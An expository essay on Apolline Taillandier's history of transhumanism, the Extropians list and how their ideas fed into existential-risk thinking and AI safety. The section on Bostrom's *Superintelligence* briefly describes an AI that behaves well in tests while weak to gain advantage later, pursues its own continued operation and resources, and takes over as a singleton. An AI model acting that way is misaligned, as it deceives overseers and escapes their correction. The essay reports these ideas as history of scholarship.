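# Apolline Taillandier on how transhumanism fed into AI safety and existential risk

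## Taillandier's question, works and sources

Apolline Taillandier is a political theorist and historian of political thought at the University of Cambridge. Her main subject is transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to fundamentally change the human condition. Transhumanists have hoped for much longer lives, higher intelligence, settlements in space and thinking machines. Some also wrote early and at length about the danger that the same technologies could destroy humanity, a worry that has since spread to computer science and government policy. Taillandier asks how one movement came to hold both the hope and the fear, and what its political ideas were.

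Taillandier argues that British and American transhumanists after the Second World War reworked liberal political ideas, applying arguments about individual freedom, markets and the general welfare to a future whose inhabitants might no longer be human. In a summary of her book project, she wrote that postwar transhumanism "turned into a set of attempts to safeguard the liberal future" (Taillandier 2023). Part of the movement then shifted its emphasis from promising limitless growth to preventing catastrophe. Writers who made this shift, above all the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, supplied arguments that philanthropists later used to justify funding artificial intelligence (AI) safety research.

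### The terms

A posthuman is a being with capacities far beyond those of present humans, such as a genetically altered descendant of people now alive or a mind that runs on a computer. Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), an essay on transhumanist ideas of world order, take their definition from Bostrom, who sees becoming posthuman as transhumanism's overarching goal. "Posthumanism", however, usually refers to a current in feminist theory and science studies that is often hostile to transhumanism. In *Lectures et langages du transhumanisme* (2019), Taillandier distinguishes posthumanists, who criticise the habit of putting a universal "human" at the centre of the world, from transhumanists, who want to increase human power over the world.

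Liberalism is the broadest of Taillandier's terms. She and Bell use it for a family of positions, from social democracy to libertarianism, that give priority to individual liberty and accept capitalism. Many American readers use "liberal" more narrowly, for someone on the moderate left. Bell and Taillandier's definition covers both Max More, a British philosopher who rejected the state altogether, and Bostrom, who has argued that states should subsidise some human enhancements and outlaw others. The claim that postwar transhumanists were mostly liberals is therefore fairly easy to support, but it is not very informative without knowing which kind of liberalism each of them held. Taillandier's work is interesting mostly for what it shows about those differences.

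An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever escape might count, but a plague that killed millions would not if civilisation later recovered. This definition does not specify how likely such events are, although Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) describe them as unlikely in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*.

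Effective altruism, the subject of that paper, is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members first gave to charities that distribute mosquito nets or deworming pills. Some later adopted longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Taillandier and colleagues describe a mild form, on which future welfare deserves significantly more weight than it now gets. They also quote a much stronger form, on which the long-term future of humanity "matters more than anything else", though a person can accept the mild form without accepting this one.

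AI safety is research and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, but people in the field disagree about which harms it covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) distinguishes a broad conception, which includes accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, from a "Catastrophic Conception" that concerns only or mainly catastrophes from future systems. The choice of definition affects Taillandier's history. If AI safety means preventing catastrophe, it is plausible from the start that the field grew out of transhumanist writing about extinction. If it also means making ordinary systems reliable, the field also has origins in engineering, and transhumanism can be only one of several sources. Taillandier and colleagues note that the computer scientist Stuart Russell presents AI safety in this second way, as adding basic engineering considerations to AI research.

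### Career and works

Taillandier studied at Sciences Po, a social sciences university in Paris. Her 2015 master's thesis was about transhumanists and their justifications for eugenics. In 2016 she began a doctorate under Jenny Andersson, a historian of futurology, with research stays at Berkeley in 2018 and Cambridge in 2019. Sciences Po awarded the doctorate on 1 June 2021. Her curriculum vitae of September 2024 lists a joint research post from 2021 to 2024 at Cambridge and at the University of Bonn's Center for Science and Thought. She is still at Cambridge, where the Institute for Technology and Humanity (2026), on its page *Apolline Taillandier*, lists her as a research fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge's biography of her, she also studies how feminist ideas have influenced computer programming and computer education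 since the 1960s.

Taillandier's work on transhumanism builds on her doctoral thesis, *In the name of posthumanity* (2021), which examines liberal thought in American, British and transnational settings from the early 1960s onwards. She traces how ideas of a posthuman future entered moral and political theory, policy analysis and machine learning.

Taillandier published two shorter works in the same year. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), in the journal *History and Theory*, compares cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. She found a different idea of how history moves in each. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Futures*, follows transhumanist visions from utopia to warnings of catastrophe. Existential risk is more prominent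 in this chapter than in the article.

The essay with Duncan Bell, a Cambridge historian of political thought, appeared in *Perspectives on Politics* in 2024. Bell and Taillandier begin four decades earlier than the thesis, with British socialist scientists after the First World War, and argue that the movement's centre later moved from socialism to liberalism and from Britain to the United States. The most recent of these works, published in *Economy and Society* in 2025, is the paper on effective altruism with the sociologist Neil Stephens and Samantha Vanderslott of the Oxford Vaccine Group. Taillandier and colleagues compare three causes that effective altruists support: treating neglected tropical diseases, growing meat from animal cells, and AI safety.

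These works come from a fairly close circle of scholars. Andersson, the thesis supervisor, co-edited the *Futures* volume, and Bell sat on the thesis committee before he became a co-author. The journal articles passed peer review, but most of the account has not yet received the wider criticism that a book attracts. Taillandier has been preparing a book for several years. In early 2023 it had the same title and subtitle as the thesis. By September 2024 Taillandier listed it as *In the Name of Posthumanity. Liberalism, Transhumanism, and the Remaking of Nature*, still in preparation. In December 2026 there was no sign that it had been published.

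### Reading texts in context

Taillandier calls the thesis's approach contextualist. A contextualist historian interprets a text through the debates its author took part in. The historian asks what a sentence means, whom the author was answering, which words the author shared with opponents, and what the author hoped to change by writing it.

A message from 1998 is one example. That year Bostrom and others founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Bostrom wrote about it to the Extropians list, an email list on which transhumanists from several countries argued throughout the 1990s. One aim of the association was to open transhumanism to a wider range of political views. The list belonged to a circle around More and the lawyer Tom W. Bell, who had defined their creed, extropianism, as transhumanism joined to libertarian politics. Duncan Bell and Taillandier read the message alongside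 that programme and the association's wish for academic respectability. In this context, Bostrom was telling libertarians on their own list that transhumanism did not belong to them, although the stated aim would sound like ordinary courtesy if read alone.

One weakness of the method is that the historian chooses the context. Transhumanists look like liberals who disagree with one another when they are read alongside liberal political theorists. Scholars of religion have read some of the same people alongside theology and found hopes of heaven. Both readings may be right, since an author can take part in more than one conversation, but the texts alone are seldom enough to establish which one mattered most. To argue that it was liberalism, Taillandier has to show that transhumanists used liberal authors and arguments, not merely that they resembled them. This is easy enough for More, who cited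 the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Robert Nozick, but harder for writers who seldom discussed political theory.

### Published texts, archives and interviews

Most of the evidence is published writing: books, philosophical articles, manifestos, the Extropians' magazine *Extropy*, and the reports and blog posts of effective altruist organisations. These texts are public and usually dated, so anyone can check what an author was prepared to defend and when their position changed. They are much weaker evidence of what the author privately believed or how many readers agreed.

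Bell and Taillandier build their essay on six people: the scientists J. B. S. Haldane, J. D. Bernal and Julian Huxley, the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, More and Bostrom. They acknowledge that the selection is not exhaustive, that it leaves out transhumanists in countries such as Russia and France, and that all six are men. They chose people whom scholars usually regard as influential, though some of the evidence for Esfandiary's influence comes from More and Bostrom, who named him as a forerunner in their own accounts of the movement. Those accounts are good evidence of whom later transhumanists wanted to claim as ancestors, but they cannot establish on their own that Esfandiary shaped More's and Bostrom's thinking as much as the two said.

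Archives can correct published texts because they hold material that was not written for bookshops or journals. Brochures in Esfandiary's papers show how the UpWingers, a small New York group he coordinated from 1976 to 1987, tried to win over strangers. They do not show whether the group succeeded, but a few strangers' replies survive in print. William Danks, reviewing Esfandiary's books for the libertarian magazine *Reason* in 1974, complained of his "outdated socialist economic views". One review is little evidence of how readers in general responded, but it shows that at least one libertarian read Esfandiary closely and refused to count him as an ally.

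The archive of the Extropians list preserves arguments in the order people made them, including objections that a magazine editor might have cut. It does not include private correspondence or the reactions of subscribers who read the list but never posted. It also cannot show how much the list influenced funders, since a donor might have encountered an idea there, in a book or in conversation. To connect a grant with a thread on the list, a historian would need evidence from the donor's side, such as a citation, a memo or an interview.

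The works also differ in how much they rely on archives, and the 2024 essay relies on them little. Bell and Taillandier cite two folders of Esfandiary's papers and one message from the Extropians list, compared with fourteen pieces from *Extropy*. The reference list gives the message's author as Bostrom, with "Tom Morrow" in brackets, but the essay itself identifies Tom Morrow as a pen name of Tom W. Bell. This is probably a clerical error, and it doesn't affect the argument. But people in this milieu changed names freely (More was born Max O'Connor, and Esfandiary became FM-2030), so anyone counting contributors to the list first has to work out who was who.

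Of Taillandier's sources, the interviews bear most directly on the question of influence. For her doctoral research, she interviewed 46 people active in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London between 2016 and 2021. She added 15 interviews on AI safety for the joint paper, for a total of 61. Her co-authors contributed 60 interviews on tropical diseases and 96 on cultured meat, and the three developed their themes together from all the material. Comparing the three topics helps to separate habits peculiar to AI safety from those that effective altruists show everywhere.

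Interviews can reveal reasons that rarely appear in grant reports. One computer science student told Taillandier and colleagues that he had doubted the arguments for AI safety, and that he was won over by population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with the number and welfare of future people. Published papers would not have revealed this. But his recollection is shaped by what he has come to believe since, and outsiders cannot check it against other records because most interviewees are identified only by their role.

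The interviews don't show how common such a path was. Taillandier and colleagues explain that Vanderslott started from a deliberately chosen group and followed their recommendations, but they give no comparable account of how Taillandier found her 46 interviewees. Taillandier's interviews also ended before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought many new people and much more public money into AI safety. Because she sought out people with ties to effective altruism, existential risk studies or transhumanism, such ties could be expected to come up. Researchers who came to AI safety through software testing or the study of machine learning failures might describe its origins quite differently.

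## What the magazines and mailing lists show about the Extropians

British scientists worked out many of the ideas in the Extropians' magazine and email list long before either existed. Bell and Taillandier start with two socialists. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in *Daedalus* (1924) that embryos would one day grow outside the womb, and that selective breeding might change human character as quickly as institutions can be changed. Five years later J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist, imagined people who replaced their organs with mechanical parts, joined their brains into a shared mind and lived in hollowed-out asteroids. Both men wanted capitalism to end, and both accepted some eugenics.

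The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, supported eugenics but rejected socialist planning. He was the first head of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, and hoped that such organisations would gradually unite humanity. He expected this to happen on Earth and thought travel to other planets a remote possibility. F. M. Esfandiary was less cautious and expected solar power to end scarcity, medicine to end death, and computer networks to let everyone take part directly in public decisions, so that governments would have nothing left to do.

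Bell and Taillandier see three shifts in this history. Transhumanism moved from socialism to liberalism, its centre moved from Britain to the United States, and computing and AI joined biology, the interwar writers' main interest, from the early Cold War. Esfandiary doesn't fit neatly into the first shift. He thought technology would make property and individual rights obsolete, and he wanted a UN-sponsored World Child Center to plan births. He fits the story better as someone later libertarians admired than as a liberal himself.

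### A magazine, an institute and a list

Max More and Tom W. Bell were students at the University of Southern California when they started *Extropy* in 1988. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. The first issue had a print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In 1992 the two founded the Extropy Institute. At its first conference, two years later in California, the roboticist Hans Moravec explained how robots would inevitably supersede humans, as the sociologist James Hughes recounts in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, ran a cover story on the Extropians in March 1995.

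Much of the argument took place on the email list. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) recalled that the quality of such discussions varied ("putting it mildly") but that the best were well ahead of printed books and journals. He added that many people first came across transhumanism on the list in the mid-1990s.

Max More supplied much of the philosophy, which Bell and Taillandier trace to three writers. He took from Friedrich Hayek the idea that markets coordinate people better than any planner. Like the novelist Ayn Rand, he thought that economic success reflected moral superiority, and that concern for equality did not justify interfering with individual rights. His image of the goal came from Friedrich Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, a being who overcomes humanity. More distrusted political parties, even libertarian ones, and called extropianism "a micro-politics, a politics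 of individual behaviour". Bell and Taillandier read this as leaving no need for any social institution except the market.

### From markets to new species

In *Order Without Orderers*, an essay in the seventh issue of *Extropy*, More (1991) started from Hayek's distinction between constructed and spontaneous orders. People design a constructed order, such as a car or a company's legal structure, for a purpose. A spontaneous order, such as a language or a market, grows without a plan as many people follow the same rules. More thought that societies work best as spontaneous orders with many planned organisations inside them. He added that socialists and believers in God both wrongly assume that complex order needs a designer.

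His economic argument is Hayek's. To run an economy, a planner would need to know what billions of people know about their own work and wants. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words, and much of the rest is out of date by the time an official collects it. Prices avoid the problem, because a producer's know-how affects what she charges even if she never explains it. The system needs only secure property rights, beginning with each person's ownership of themselves.

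More then applied the argument to human enhancement. Governments had failed at planning industry, so he saw no reason to trust them to transform the species. He argued that people free to experiment on themselves would discover things that a single plan would miss, and that a free society would give them reasons to share what they found. He therefore wanted to abolish the US Food and Drug Administration and seek constitutional protection for self-modification. Parents would decide their children's genetic make-up without government interference.

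Max More expected states to survive on Earth for some time, but thought groups in space could build habitats to suit their own politics, religion or preferred kind of body. He borrowed Robert Nozick's phrase "framework for utopia" for this arrangement, in which people choose among many communities. Meanwhile, he thought Extropians should "prepare the way for new species branching off from homo sapiens". He had introduced property rights and free exchange as a way to coordinate producers and consumers, but by this point they had become the ground rules for relations between posthuman species.

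More also argued the reverse, that enhancement would make a free market work better. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had found that players in a repeated game cooperate more when they expect to meet again. More reasoned that people who lived for centuries would keep meeting, and that computer networks would stop them from leaving a bad reputation behind, so people would gain less from fraud and violence. He also suggested that designers could use a kind of market to coordinate the parts of an artificial mind, similar to the software proposed by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, two libertarian futurists, in which programs bid against each other for memory and disk space.

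The argument is weakest where it moves from goods to bodies. If a firm makes a bad product, its customers can go elsewhere. Market prices don't correct parents who choose badly for a child, and the child, who suffers most of the harm, never agreed to the experiment. Max More saw that people's decisions about children could burden others. He proposed making parents answer for the social costs, beginning with the removal of tax subsidies for education, but this would do nothing for the child.

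More used biological evolution as a model of spontaneous order, but transhumanists want to remake the bodies that evolution produced, so a spontaneous order cannot be good simply because nobody planned it. He accepted this during an argument on the mailing list in 1996, writing that extropians need not approve of every such order. He had also been thinking for more than a year about dropping the phrase "spontaneous order" from the Extropian Principles, the movement's short creed, partly because it confused people. He later replaced it with "open society". Bostrom took the change as a sign that More was moving away from libertarianism. He may be right about the later years, but in 1996 More still maintained that free markets produced better results than any other known system.

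More's references also complicate the longer lineage. His ideas resemble Haldane's and Bernal's, but this essay gives no sign that he got them from either man. His select bibliography lists six essays by Hayek and nothing by Haldane, Bernal or Esfandiary. He did discuss H. G. Wells, a major influence on Haldane and Bernal, but only to reject Wells's vision of a world planned by scientific experts. More later named Esfandiary as a forerunner.

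### Private law and the high seas

In the essay, More declined to settle whether a market needs a state to enforce property rights. His co-editor, Tom W. Bell (1991), went further in *Privately Produced Law*, published in the same issue. He observed that almost everyone in the newly free countries of Eastern Europe wanted to privatise farms and steel mills, and asked what else should be privatised. Duncan Bell and Taillandier place the article within anarcho-capitalism, the view that private firms and contracts can replace the state entirely, including the police and national defence. They write that some extropians wanted to keep a minimal state, but most did not. The Libertarian Alliance in London, a group outside the movement, reprinted the article as a pamphlet.

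Hal Finney (1997), a regular on the list and one of its doubters, pointed out that if people buy their laws on a market, the majority's tastes will affect the prices. Living under a libertarian rule that most people despise might cost more than its supporters can pay, so a free market in law could produce laws that libertarians dislike.

Writing as Tom Morrow, Tom W. Bell proposed that extropians move away from a hostile majority and form a community called Extropia, which people could join only by explicitly agreeing to. Morrow (1998) summarised the plan for a subscriber who could not find the article. Extropians would found a series of organisations, each offering more room to live by their principles than the one before. Extropia would settle in international waters and join similar communities in a loose alliance, with free trade and offshore banking. Morrow had a site in mind, the Mascarene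 Plateau, an area of shallow water in the Indian Ocean. Bell and Taillandier see the plan as a forerunner of "seasteading", the later movement to build settlements at sea.

### The World Transhumanist Association

By 1998 some transhumanists wanted an organisation that did not expect them to be libertarians. In *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, posted to the list on 2 February, Bostrom (1998) announced a new body that aimed to turn transhumanism "into a mainstream academic discipline". His co-founder was David Pearce, a British utilitarian who wanted to use drugs, and perhaps later genetic engineering, to abolish suffering in humans and other animals.

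Three days later Bostrom wrote to the list again, calling the association "a symbiont and ally" of the Extropy Institute and denying that it was a rival. The original message, *Re: Where are the Women? & WTA & Cryonics*, came from his address and has his signature at the bottom, which confirms that Tom Morrow's name in Bell and Taillandier's reference list is a mistake.

"Split" is therefore too strong a word if it suggests that a faction walked out. Natasha More, an artist who later became the institute's president, congratulated Bostrom on the list, and Max More contributed to the association's founding FAQ. In his history seven years later, Bostrom said more bluntly that the founders had wanted a more mature transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. Bell and Taillandier also associate extropianism with Bostrom's phrase "Californian spirit",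 but in the history he used it about scientists on the movement's earlier fringes, before discussing *Extropy*.

The political disagreement was still real. Bell and Taillandier quote Bostrom's later view that the libertarian approach is "less appropriate" to reproduction than to other areas. He also doubted that an invisible hand would preserve leisure and play, which people value but which do not help them compete. This amounts to a direct objection to *Order Without Orderers*. If competition among posthumans rewards only those who give up such things, a spontaneous order could destroy much of what made enhancement attractive. His work on existential risk later gave him another reason to want governments involved.

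Bostrom's message also includes a story about why respectability mattered. After he took part in a public debate on cloning, people told him that his side had the better arguments. When he asked whether they had voted for it, they said of course not. Good arguments were evidently not enough, and a university could give them an authority that a Californian magazine lacked. The association acquired a peer-reviewed *Journal of Transhumanism* and by 2005 had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

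### Two other histories

Bostrom's history was part of the same effort. It first appeared in the association's journal, by then called the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. It starts some 3,600 years before Haldane, with the Sumerian epic in which King Gilgamesh seeks a herb that will save him from death, then moves through the Renaissance to Francis Bacon and the Enlightenment. Bostrom traces transhumanism to "rational humanism", which relies on science and critical reason instead of revelation. He plays down Nietzsche and suggests that transhumanists probably have at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill, the English liberal and utilitarian.

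Bell and Taillandier mention Enlightenment forerunners too, but hold that such hopes took their modern form only after Darwin and the rise of genetics. The two accounts differ mostly in what they leave out. Bostrom describes Haldane's and Bernal's predictions but not their socialism. He condemns state-imposed eugenics programmes, but doesn't mention that Haldane and Huxley campaigned for eugenics of their own. These omissions make transhumanism look more respectable. But he supports Bell and Taillandier on one point. He writes that after Nazism and Stalinism, many optimistic futurists grew suspicious of collective social change and put their hopes in science and technology. This is roughly how a participant would describe the shift from socialism to liberalism.

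In *Extropia's Children Redux*, the collected version of a seven-part series, the writer Jon Evans (2023) traces cryptocurrencies, effective altruism, the debate over AI risk, and rationalism (a movement of people who try to reason better) back to the Extropians list. He also links the list to cult-like communities and to neoreaction, a current of anti-democratic thought. Shared membership makes some of these links plausible, since Bostrom, Finney and the economist Robin Hanson all took part in the list, and More's 1991 essay already recommended Hanson's scheme for betting on scientific questions. But people who meet on a list may get their later ideas elsewhere, and effective altruists who started out funding mosquito nets may have learned nothing from the Extropians. Bell and Taillandier cover fewer people and make a narrower claim, which is easier to check against what each person wrote.

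### Who is missing

Bell and Taillandier explain in their notes that their history focuses on six men because the movement was male-dominated. They name Natasha Vita-More (Natasha More in 1998) and Martine Rothblatt among a handful of prominent women. Their description is fair, and the mailing list's archives suggest how the movement came to be male-dominated.

Bostrom sent his message of 5 February to a thread called "Where are the Women?" He suggested presenting the women already on the list as role models, and wondered whether women might prefer topics such as personal relationships to nanotechnology, though he admitted that he might just be prejudiced. Natasha More loved the idea of role models. The next day Kathryn Aegis (1998) wrote that when she became the first woman to post to a separate transhumanist list, at least fifteen men told her they did not want her there, and two asked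 its owner to remove her. Other men defended her through two weeks of argument. Since then, she said, many women had told her that they had read the two lists for a while and left, most because of the misogyny they saw.

This is one person's account, but Aegis gave it in front of people who could have contradicted her. A subscriber who objected to her message called the men "fifteen idiots" and disputed only that he shared responsibility for them. Aegis later contributed to the association's FAQ, and Bostrom's history lists her as a contributor with Pearce and Max More. Bell and Taillandier's essay does not mention her, and it mentions Pearce only in a note. An account centred on both of them would make the 1998 debate look less like a disagreement between two kinds of liberal, since Pearce cared above all about suffering and Aegis was a feminist and disability rights activist.

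Taillandier has since written about gender in *La Silicon Valley a-t-elle peur du genre ?* ("Is Silicon Valley afraid of gender?"), published in the winter 2026 issue of the French journal *Multitudes*. She considers the alliance between Silicon Valley and Donald Trump, and rejects the view that it follows logically from either the authoritarianism of digital culture or the conservatism of libertarian thought. She argues that transhumanists challenged the traditional family and the limits of the body, but also challenged feminist ideas about the cyborg, and that a project to overcome nature could still reproduce conventional views of men and women. The older sources support her argument. Esfandiary hoped that artificial wombs would free women from childbearing, and More thought that people were beginning to outgrow sexism, but men on a transhumanist list were telling Aegis to go away.

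## How existential risk entered transhumanist writing

By the early 2000s, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both from the Extropians list, were writing at length about how the technologies they hoped for might kill everyone. Yudkowsky was a self-taught American writer on AI who had joined the list as a teenager. Taillandier's two 2021 publications classify transhumanist futures differently, but this kind of writing fits both classifications.

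### Two classifications

In *History and Theory*, Taillandier sorts mostly American writing since the 1960s into three accounts of how the posthuman future would come about. In a Promethean future, individuals bring it about through unlimited freedom to remake themselves with technology. In a spontaneous future, the market brings it about by ordering knowledge that people hold separately. A scalar future depends on rationally adding up individual interests over the long term. Taillandier treats all three as liberal ideas of how history moves, written when liberals were rethinking what future they could offer.

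Max More fits the first two types about equally well, since he took his ideal person from Nietzsche and his economics from Hayek. Bostrom's reasoning about future generations is the clearest case of the scalar type. The types match the article's three technologies only loosely. Cryonics suits the Promethean type, because its customers are trying to save their own lives, and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler was enthusiastic about markets. But Yudkowsky wrote about nanotechnology and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) as parts of a single race.

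The Oxford chapter, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, uses political labels instead. It links "libertarian" with revolutionary change, "liberal" with gradual evolution through the ethical use of enhancement, and "conservative" with reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation last. Conservatives in this sense want to preserve the chance of a very long future, which may not belong to humans as they now are. They need not be conservative in party politics.

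These labels describe arguments better than people, since Bostrom counts as both a liberal and a conservative: he defended state-subsidised enhancement in the same years that he wrote about extinction. The chapter's title suggests a sequence from expansion to threat. Yudkowsky's texts are a good test of that sequence because he published his plans at each stage.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky began with the Singularity, the term that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularized for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. In *Sites*, a message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" and stated its advice: "Get to the Singularity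 as fast as possible!" He thought discussing what would happen afterwards was futile because people cannot understand beings smarter than themselves.

He argued that if some things really are valuable, a superintelligence would be better than people at discovering what they are, and if nothing is valuable, nobody loses anything whatever the machine does. On this view, there was no need to design the machine's goals.

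In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he kept revising, Yudkowsky (1999) defined failure as any event that "sterilizes Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System". A war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure". He expected the danger to come from nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, which might produce weapons able to destroy humanity. His remedy was an AI that could repeatedly improve its own design, ideally by 2005 and at the latest by 2010, so that at least one superhuman mind would be powerful enough to prevent catastrophe. He thought supporters should fight attempts to regulate AI and evade any that succeeded, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

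The distinction between extinction and a disaster that humanity survives is central to existential risk. It had already appeared in a plan for building superintelligence, though at this stage it was a reason to build superintelligence as quickly as possible.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced his attitude toward technology to a book he read at nine, Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to people who predicted famine and exhausted resources. The book left him suspicious of anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits, because he assumed they wanted either applause or regulation. He told a reader that he noticed the danger of engineered plagues only after that of nanotechnology. Nuclear weapons had never struck him as likely to kill everyone.

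In July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his supporters created the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Within a year its main subject was "Friendly AI", which *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines as AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to describe a design that would make a machine benevolent, and warned that AI minds could differ greatly from human ones. He sent a draft to the Extropians list for comment before the official launch.

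Yudkowsky still distrusted government after he stopped trusting superintelligence. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2003) objected that the institute had ignored politics. He quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and his view that the most advanced projects would tend to make AI friendly without them.

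By his own account, Yudkowsky took the danger fully seriously only in late 2002. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalled that he had once believed the Singularity was "invulnerable", meaning that it would be too intelligent to go wrong if humanity lived long enough to reach it. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he did not really believe that he could fail. Then he re-examined his 1997 designs and concluded that, if they had worked at all, they would have killed everyone. He decided to stop planning to write code until he knew how to do it safely. He wrote this account six years later, and it reads like a conversion story, but the 1999 plan supports its description of his earlier beliefs.

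Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, commented under the essay that the strategy was risky. He thought making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful system, so the careful team would probably finish after its rivals. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete design to work on. Another reader answered that there was no point in being first to build a machine that did harm. Yudkowsky had once made the same argument about rivals as Legg.

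Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence to arrive and still expected it to settle humanity's future. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that it should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, as far as their wishes agreed. This is close to Taillandier's scalar type, with a machine adding up people's wishes. Later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from rapidly self-improving AI, though they still expected enormous benefits if things went well.

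### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom turned similar worries into academic philosophy. In *Existential Risks*, published in the World Transhumanist Association's journal in 2002, he argued that people are badly prepared for such dangers because they learned to live with fires, epidemics and wars by suffering them and adjusting. Nobody can adjust after extinction, so people must act before the first failure instead of relying on trial and error.

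Bostrom argued that markets and governments will probably do too little to reduce the risk of extinction. Reducing it benefits everyone, including people not yet born, whether or not they pay for it. A company that made the world slightly safer could charge almost none of them, so markets will supply too little safety. Governments have a similar problem, since a country that pays for protection shares the benefit with all the others. One country may also endanger the rest. Bostrom therefore thought that the usual moral objection to violating sovereignty is "overridden … by the necessity to prevent the destruction of humankind", as Bell and Taillandier quote him. More, by contrast, had hoped that people who disliked one political system could move to another.

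The paper's categories show how much of Bostrom's idea of catastrophe came from transhumanism. He called sudden extinction a "bang". A "crunch" was a future in which people survive but never become posthuman. In a "shriek" they become posthuman in some narrow and undesirable form, and in a "whimper" a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what made it valuable. People who lived contentedly for another million years with their present bodies and minds might therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe. Someone who does not want posthumans to exist can still fear extinction, but has no reason to count the failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe. Bostrom wrote that it would be a mistake to put the combined probability of these outcomes below 25 per cent.

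*Astronomical Waste*, published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. In it, Bostrom first argued for settling space quickly, because stars are burning energy that could support people. Counting only biological humans in the nearby supercluster of galaxies, he put the loss at about 100 trillion potential lives per second of delay. Including simulated minds would make it far larger.

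Although this seems to support Yudkowsky's advice of 1996, Bostrom concluded the opposite, that a utilitarian who wants the largest total of welfare should accept a realistic delay in return for even a small gain in safety. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years, each equally valuable. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is then worth 1 per cent of it, or 10 million years. A delay of less than 10 million years loses less than this, and any realistic delay would last only years or decades.

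The calculation depends on counting people who will exist only if things go well. Bostrom acknowledged that some utilitarians care only about people who exist already or will exist anyway. They don't count it as a loss if other possible people never exist, but a delay in curing ageing could deprive everyone now alive of a very long life. They should still want to avoid extinction, but speed matters much more to them. The calculation also assumes that people can tell which actions lower the risk. If a delay leaves the world exposed to some other danger for longer, the calculation may favour speed instead.

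In an essay on AI ethics from the same year, Bostrom applied this to the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that it would be better to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not protect them from a dangerous superintelligence. Yudkowsky had planned the same order in 1999. Bostrom added that a machine built to make paperclips might turn the Earth into paperclip factories unless its designers gave it better goals.

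### Oxford and *Superintelligence*

In 2005 Bostrom became director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, within what became the James Martin School. The institute brought the two sides of his work together. Bell and Taillandier describe its research programme on the ethics of human enhancement, its utilitarian arguments about future welfare, and the large donations it received from the technology industry. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish veteran of the Extropians list, worked there for many years, and Drexler later joined. The institute gave them the academic authority that Bostrom had wanted for transhumanism in 1998. It closed in 2024.

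Around the time he founded it, Bostrom introduced the "singleton", a single decision-making entity at the highest level of world order. The term refers only to the degree of control, so it could apply to a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. A singleton could end arms races and stop competition from eroding whatever does not help people compete, but a bad one could make its mistakes permanent.

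*Superintelligence* (2014) explained how an AI might become a singleton by accident. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an intelligent machine need not be kind. Machines with very different final goals would also share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If one system improved itself quickly enough, it might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. It might also behave well while weak because that would help it later, so good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret. The designers would then have to get its goals right at the first attempt, as the 2002 paper had said of extinction in general. Much of this depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improved slowly and many systems competed, people would have more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

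Bell and Taillandier conclude that this vision limits revolution to technology and keeps the main principles of the existing international order. Unlike Haldane and Bernal, Bostrom did not want to end capitalism, and he expected states and companies to coordinate. The best evidence for Bell and Taillandier's reading is a 2020 chapter in which Bostrom and two co-authors who worked on AI policy, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, wrote that anyone who dislikes large shifts of wealth and power should "regard continuity as a desideratum". Bell and Taillandier see this as conservative in effect, because keeping the present balance of power also keeps present inequalities in place until some later redistribution.

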